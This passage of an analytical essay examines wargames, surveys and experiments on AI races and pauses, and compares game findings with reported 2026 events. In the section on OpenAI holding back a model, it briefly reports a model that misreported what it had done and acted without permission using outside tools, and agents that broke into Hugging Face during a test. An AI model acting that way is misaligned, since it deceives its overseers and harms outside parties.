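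They then put similar crises to 208 people in a survey and got a different result. About 33% of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only large weapons, compared with 64% when they also had the new ones. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and the new weapons added nuclear options to the list. Respondents also faced no opponent who could retaliate. Far fewer ranked a nuclear option first, about 9% without the new weapons and 15% with them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

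Asking officials whether they would exploit a rival's pause could exaggerate the danger in the same way. But the game isn't necessarily more accurate, because its players were students and online workers using an abstract map, and there is no record of real nuclear exchanges to compare with either method.

### What players didn't know about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that deals with AI more directly. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis simulations with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a rival nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One received an estimate of the rival's military and intelligence AI, while the other knew that the rival used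 AI but not how capable it was.

The organisers scripted the rival's moves, a design wargamers call *1.5-sided*. The moves escalated over three rounds from a territorial dispute to missile strikes on both countries. Both groups faced the same provocations, so any difference in their behaviour could not come from one group facing a more aggressive opponent.

The two groups chose similar mixtures of diplomatic, economic and military measures and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know the capabilities of the rival's AI chose a more forceful conventional response. They argued that escalating sharply would stop the crisis from growing.

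This finding could be a fluke. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the missing information had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so 29 players provide less information than 29 people deciding alone.

CSIS concludes from the similarities that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the experiment can't show this because the rival had AI in both groups. The organisers recommend adding a version in which the rival has none. The third-round result gives only an idea to test about pauses. If uncertainty about a rival's AI does make people more aggressive, a company that pauses and lets outsiders examine its systems may provoke less hostility than one that only says it has stopped.

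A larger experiment, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), placed 580 players in 115 teams and randomly gave each team a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both or neither. Fear of their own weakness gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The ability to hack the enemy was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The researchers could trace this willingness to overconfidence because they had the teams' written plans and transcripts of their discussions.

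These designs give up some of the interaction that makes a wargame useful. *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider's archive record of the hacking game, describes it as one-sided, with two separate moves and no adjudication. Neither that game nor the CSIS simulations had a live opponent who could respond to the players. Players in SIGNAL responded to one another, but on a map that did not resemble any real crisis.

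### Do people race because their rivals do?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested people in a much simpler setting, analysing the choices of 338 participants who played companies racing in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money. The company that finished ahead won a large prize, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to lose everything. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

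The researchers publicly registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people tended to copy their rival. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high when the rival had just made an unsafe move as when the rival had made a safe one. Players who were behind also took more risks. Both patterns are mildly encouraging for a leader thinking of slowing down, since a player's caution seemed to encourage caution in the rival, and a smaller lead leaves fewer people feeling left behind.

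But the researchers did not assign the rival's moves, so they warn against treating these patterns as causal. Suppose Anna plays unsafe in round three, Ben answers with an unsafe move in round four, and Anna plays unsafe again in round five. Anna may be copying Ben, or she may be continuing as before. A follow-up could replace Ben with a program that plays safe in round four in a random half of the games and unsafe in the rest.

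The game also leaves out much of what makes an AI race dangerous. An unsafe company risks only its own winnings, so nobody can cause a disaster that hurts everyone. In each round, two unsafe companies earn twice as much as two safe ones. A safe company still moves at two-thirds of the unsafe speed, so the safe option isn't a pause.

### How many games are enough?

The number of games needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. Suppose players escalate in 30% of games without a safety move, and the organisers want to detect a rise to 60%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of games in each group is:

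n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.45 is the average of the two escalation rates, and the 0.3 at the end is the difference between them. The total of 84 games is nearly twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years, and detecting a smaller effect would take far more.

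| Escalation without the move | Escalation with the move | Games in each group | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 24 | 48 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 | 84 |
| 30% | 45% | 163 | 326 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 | 712 |

By the same arithmetic, a small experiment that finds no effect proves little. With 29 independent players split evenly, CSIS would have detected a rise from 30% to 60% only a little over a third of the time. Lamparth and colleagues ran a Taiwan crisis game with 48 teams and detected no effect from the accuracy of the AI weapon. An experiment with 24 teams in each group would miss a rise from 30% to 60% almost half the time, so accuracy may matter more than their result suggests.

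According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. If the chance of a team delaying were 7% in each game, 43 independent games would still pass without a delay about one time in twenty (0.93⁴³ ≈ 0.04), so the true rate could be close to 7%. The facilitators offered teams this choice in almost all the games, so excluding the exceptions would raise that figure only slightly. The games also shared facilitators and drew on similar groups of players, so they provide less evidence than independent games would.

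### Animal advocates try out their own tactics

A group that can't run 84 games can still run one to decide which reactions to test properly. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw. They spent three hours playing a game adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise, testing their usual tactics in a world approaching AGI. The players represented governments, AI companies, farming businesses, donors and the media as well as animal advocates.

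Several tactics failed. Advocates campaigned in Africa against Golden Wing, a Chinese system that used AI to farm caged chickens, but consumers cared more about its cheap, plentiful meat. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and briefly succeeded. Then American companies developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The government also revoked or froze some groups' charitable status after lobbying by the farming industry.

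The employees' job losses and the charities' loss of charitable status look like backfire from the strike and the campaigns, but AGI might have cost the employees their jobs anyway, and farming lobbyists might have attacked the charities even without the campaigns. The organisers could test the strike's effect by running the game with and without it and comparing how the government treats the movement. They would also need to keep players focused on animals. A short-lived agreement to pause AI collapsed, the game ended close to a world war, and Sentient Futures said that next time it would make players direct more of their actions towards animals.

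### Testing a pause by the leading company

A matched test could examine the proposal that the leading AI company should halt its largest training runs for six months. In this invented example, the leader is three months ahead and each game lasts about two hours.

In half the games, the company announces the halt at the start of the second turn. In the other half, it announces at the same point that training will continue as planned. The two announcements are equally long and prominent, so that players don't react more strongly to one just because it sounds like more important news.

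Four people play the head of the second-placed American company, the head of the leading Chinese company, and senior officials from the two governments. The organisers script the leader's behaviour, because an unusually persuasive player in that role could make the pause look better than it is. The four players can bargain, threaten one another and respond to each other's reactions, which the CSIS players could not do with their scripted opponent.

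The main outcome is whether a company races. The organisers count it as racing if, within three turns of the announcement, it moves at least a tenth of its computing power from safety work to training or cancels a planned safety test. They also record attacks and decisions to join the pause, but treat any differences in these as ideas to test later. Players don't know which turn will be the last.

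An assistant removes references to the pause from the record before two judges classify the players' actions. The judges also guess which version of the game each record came from. If they guess right much more than half the time, knowing about the pause may have influenced their classifications. Fixed rules determine what each action achieves, and each facilitator runs the same number of games of each version, so that their habits affect both equally.

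Suppose at least one company races in 13 of the 42 games without a pause (31%) and in 25 of the 42 with one (60%). The difference is about 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 49. The organisers would have good evidence that the pause caused some of the racing in their game.

They still wouldn't know whether the pause backfired. If the pause directly removes 10 points of risk and racing adds 30, the pause backfires only if it increases the chance of racing by more than 33 percentage points. The estimated increase of 29 percentage points gives a net change in risk of about −1 point, with a confidence interval from −8 to +5. The 10 and the 30 are also guesses, and more games won't make them more accurate.

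### Using the players' reasons to improve the pause

Each player logs every action, the reason for it and what they think the leader is trying to do. They write each entry before they learn the result, so it can't influence their explanation. Players in the games without a pause keep the same log. If "we want to take the lead" appears equally often in both versions, that motive doesn't explain the extra racing.

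| Reason in a player's log | Possible change to the pause |
|---|---|
| We can overtake them before they restart | Begin only when the main competitors also stop |
| They must be hiding a breakthrough | Let outside inspectors see what the company is training |
| Their customers will come to us | Halt new training but keep selling existing products |
| Our government will blame us if China gets ahead | Brief both governments before the announcement |

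People don't always know why they did something, so these changes need testing too. Suppose "they must be hiding a breakthrough" is by far the most common reason, and the organisers add inspectors to the proposal. They then recruit new players and randomly assign them to a game with no pause, the original pause or a pause with inspectors. They repeat the first two versions because the new players may have different expectations about AI, so comparing them only with the earlier players would be unfair.

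If the inspectors reduce racing from 60% to 30%, 42 games of each version should usually be enough to detect the drop. That makes 126 games and 504 players, fewer than the 580 in the experiment by Schneider and colleagues. If the inspectors only reduce racing to 45%, the organisers would need about 173 games of each version.

### Checking the reaction before changing the plan

A matched test can show that a pause caused racing among these players, in this scenario. Planners should check this result against other kinds of evidence before rewriting a real policy. Tecott advises against using wargames for questions that existing data can answer. If players say that customers will abandon a company that pauses, sales records from earlier product delays may be a better guide. If the Chinese player doubles the size of a training run within a month, an engineer can estimate whether the real company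 has enough chips and electricity to do so.

Planners can also test the pause in a different scenario, perhaps one with a larger lead or less tension over Taiwan, and see whether players still react the same way. A survey could put the same decision to more people, including officials who don't have time for a game. If the survey and the game give different results, as they did over nuclear weapons, planners should find out why before relying on either.

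The strength of the evidence should determine how much they change. In another invented example, planners think there is a 20% chance that a pause would make real rivals race. They expect a game to show this reaction 60% of the time if it is real, and 20% of the time if it isn't, because the choice of players or rules could produce it anyway. A game that shows the reaction raises their estimate to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43%. A second, independent source of equal quality that also showed the reaction would raise it to about 69%.

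At 43%, adding inspectors is worthwhile if they cost little and don't delay the pause. Cancelling the pause would give up its direct benefit to avoid a reaction that the planners think probably won't happen.

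## Comparing game results with events of 2025 and 2026

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising ended in July 2024. In 2026, real companies and governments faced some of the same decisions as the players, which allows a rough check on the games. People may act as the players did without their decisions backfiring, so the check needs to cover outcomes as well as behavior.

### OpenAI holds back a model

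No team in the games delayed its final AI system for safety reasons, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

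The match is loose because OpenAI's delay did not come at the game's final level of AI. A team that waits at the end of Intelligence Rising may never get another turn, while OpenAI lost only a few weeks and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI also had a reason for caution that the game leaves out, the risk of being sued. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that companies face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

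OpenAI's decision covered the release, not the research. Many of the known incidents that year involved internal models that the company never meant to release. In one, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's pauses in training are more relevant to the danger from internal models. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes a pause of just over two weeks during work on GPT-6 Astra, and says that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in September. These pauses resemble the early ones that the game's facilitators thought often prevented catastrophe.

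Competitors kept releasing models after OpenAI's decision. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to the companies' announcements. Meta's launch came only two weeks after the decision, too soon for the decision to have started the project. A backfire would require a rival to have launched earlier than planned or skipped a safety test because OpenAI was waiting, and release dates alone aren't enough to establish that.

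Rivals' statements were friendlier. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX agreed that a slower pace was needed, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in the games also praised safety while racing, so the promise about evaluators is better evidence than the statements of support.

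### Weapons work and the Pentagon

In quite a few games, American technology companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy, though some refused. In reality, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. After talks failed, the government announced on 27 February 2026 that it would remove Anthropic from its supply chain, and in March it formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

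OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. By 1 May the Pentagon had deals with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Claude had until recently been the only AI model available on those networks (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*).

Anthropic's refusal may not have backfired, even though the company lost its place to competitors that accepted broader terms. The result should be compared with what would have happened if Anthropic had given in, which would have let the Pentagon use Claude without the limits Anthropic insisted on. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but kept the right to build in technical safeguards, and its models were to run only in the cloud, not on weapons. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and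 Nvidia* reports that several of the companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. If those assurances hold, the military may face tighter limits than it would have if Anthropic had agreed.

The limits in OpenAI's Pentagon deal may not hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that Anthropic wanted human oversight of autonomous weapons, whereas Altman spoke of human "responsibility" for the use of force. A government can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired, so Altman's wording may not require a human to oversee the decision to fire.

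In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, which created another way for Anthropic's stand to backfire. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what it needed. The dissenting judge argued that the ruling lets the government make any contractor choose between accepting its demands and risking the same label, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. If other companies weaken their models' safety restrictions to avoid that choice, Anthropic's stand will have backfired. The May deals aren't evidence either way, because the companies signed them before the ruling.

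The courts also disagreed about what the government was reacting to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court, ruling on a parallel designation under another law, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. The appeals court saw no causal connection with the company's speech and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Game organisers can investigate motives more easily because they can ask players for their reasons when no one has a legal case to protect.

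### Governments that act after the release

Government players mostly responded to products that companies had already released. The American measures of June 2026 partly fit this pattern. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

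Forcing a company to withdraw models it has already released is a late reaction. Players seldom tried forward-looking measures like access before release. The government imposed and lifted its restriction within 19 days, which a game with two-year turns can't represent.

The government reacted more slowly to the companies' own warnings. AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the government to help control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, swarms of AI agents might be powerful enough to take over the internet. Trump called such fears a hoax and said that America must stay ahead of China. Yet on 20 November he said that the technology "may be too super" and announced that the United States and China would set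 up joint guardrails. By then, growing technology outages had led to the replacement of the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This sequence resembles what the facilitators predicted, that governments would re-engage after a warning shot, although the outages may not be what changed Trump's mind.

Amodei's warning might have backfired if Trump's answer had led companies to speed up. But Trump already opposed regulation, arguing that it would help China, so the warning did not cause his opposition. Two weeks later, Mint reported that OpenAI and Anthropic intended to slow their internal progress.

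The June restrictions could backfire in a less visible way, by giving a company that expects officials to withdraw its models a reason to tell them less about what those models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI's handling of a discovery announced in December is evidence against this, at least for now.

### Disclosing a weakness in encryption

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and urged everyone to move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

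RAND's exercises had raised similar questions about whom to tell of a danger and when. The closest parallel is Cyber Surprise, in which American officials wanted to exploit their access to Chinese networks before China closed the holes. Anyone who has already found the weaknesses in real cryptography now has the same incentive to exploit them before they are fixed. Everyone else has learned from the announcement that such weaknesses exist.

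In an invented example, attackers have a 10% chance of finding a weakness in time if nobody announces it, and 80% of systems are still vulnerable when they do, so the expected loss is 8% of systems. An announcement doubles the attackers' chance to 20%, but it also persuades enough organisations to upgrade that only 30% of systems are still vulnerable, and the expected loss falls to 6%. The announcement would backfire if it raised the attackers' chance above about 27%. Withholding the method is meant to keep that chance lower.

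The public reaction is hard to judge so soon. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography. *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a Czech report from ČT24, cites Axios' view that the companies were trying to calm fears about encryption. Investors' losses are a cost of the announcement, but they don't make an attack more likely. The announcement would backfire if the news led someone to look for and attack systems that haven't yet been upgraded.

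### Washington and Beijing start talking

Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and players usually broke the ones they made. In reality, the American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In August, the American think tank CNAS judged in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the prospects for AI diplomacy had improved. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

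They met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is close to one of the limits over which the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, though the word "major" would still allow smaller autonomous attacks.

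The incident channel closely matches the private line to Beijing that all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted in place before a crisis. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported in mid-November that Bessent had not said whether the channel was operating. Trump also gave no details when he announced joint guardrails.

These talks don't yet test the games' pessimistic results about treaties. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development, so neither has given up anything that the other could exploit by cheating. They also continue to compete, and the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, days before the leaders met. This extended an existing policy and gives no reason to think that the talks backfired. The games that ended best began with years of trust-building,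 and these talks might turn out to be the same kind of effort. But most of the games that ended badly also included plenty of negotiation.

### Matches are easy to find afterwards

Anyone who compares old games with recent news already knows what happened and can pick the events that fit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sorted the games' recurring features into twelve groups. If each group had an independent 30% chance of resembling some prominent event by luck, at least four would match about half the time, so four matches would be no reason to trust the games.

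Vague findings also make the games hard to compare with real events. Companies in the games "often" traded weapons work for favours and sometimes refused, so OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's refusal both fit the results. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model contradicts the finding that nobody delayed at the end, but supports the finding about early pauses. Results that fit any outcome can't be shown to be wrong or used to predict what a company will do next.

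Even a precise match between a game and later events might not mean that the players learned anything from the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that experts in international relations would have expected many of the recurring patterns. If those experts could have predicted the dispute over autonomous weapons without playing, the match shows only that the players were well informed.

Games can also change the events they are supposed to predict. Four of the 43 games were run for groups from AI companies. If a manager who saw a simulated race end in disaster later argued for delaying a real model, the delay would count as a failed prediction, even though the game had the effect its designers wanted.

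### Writing the predictions down first

Organisers can avoid most of these problems by asking players for dated predictions at the end of a game. Each prediction should state what must happen, by when, and who will decide whether it has. Players also give a probability, so that a confident mistake scores worse than a hesitant one. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A player who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

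A second group should read the same briefing and make the same predictions without playing. If the players score better than this group over several dozen questions, they probably learned something from the game that they would not have learned from the briefing alone. CNAS recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and the organisers of that exercise could collect predictions this way with little extra work.

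The events of 2026 suggest some questions that organisers could ask now:

| Prediction to record | What would count as a yes |
|---|---|
| A rival speeds up after a company delays a model for safety | Within 60 days, it releases a model earlier than it had announced |
| The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes others drop their limits | By the end of 2027, another supplier removes a published ban on autonomous weapons |
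| The US and China use their incident channel | By the end of 2027, either government confirms that it has reported an incident |
| Attackers exploit the weaknesses in cryptography | By July 2027, a government agency confirms an attack that used one of them |

Because companies sometimes bring launches forward for ordinary commercial reasons, players who answer the first question should also predict how often this happens in a 60-day period when no competitor has delayed a model. Comparing that rate with the rate after a delay would require many delays, and the leading companies have announced very few so far.
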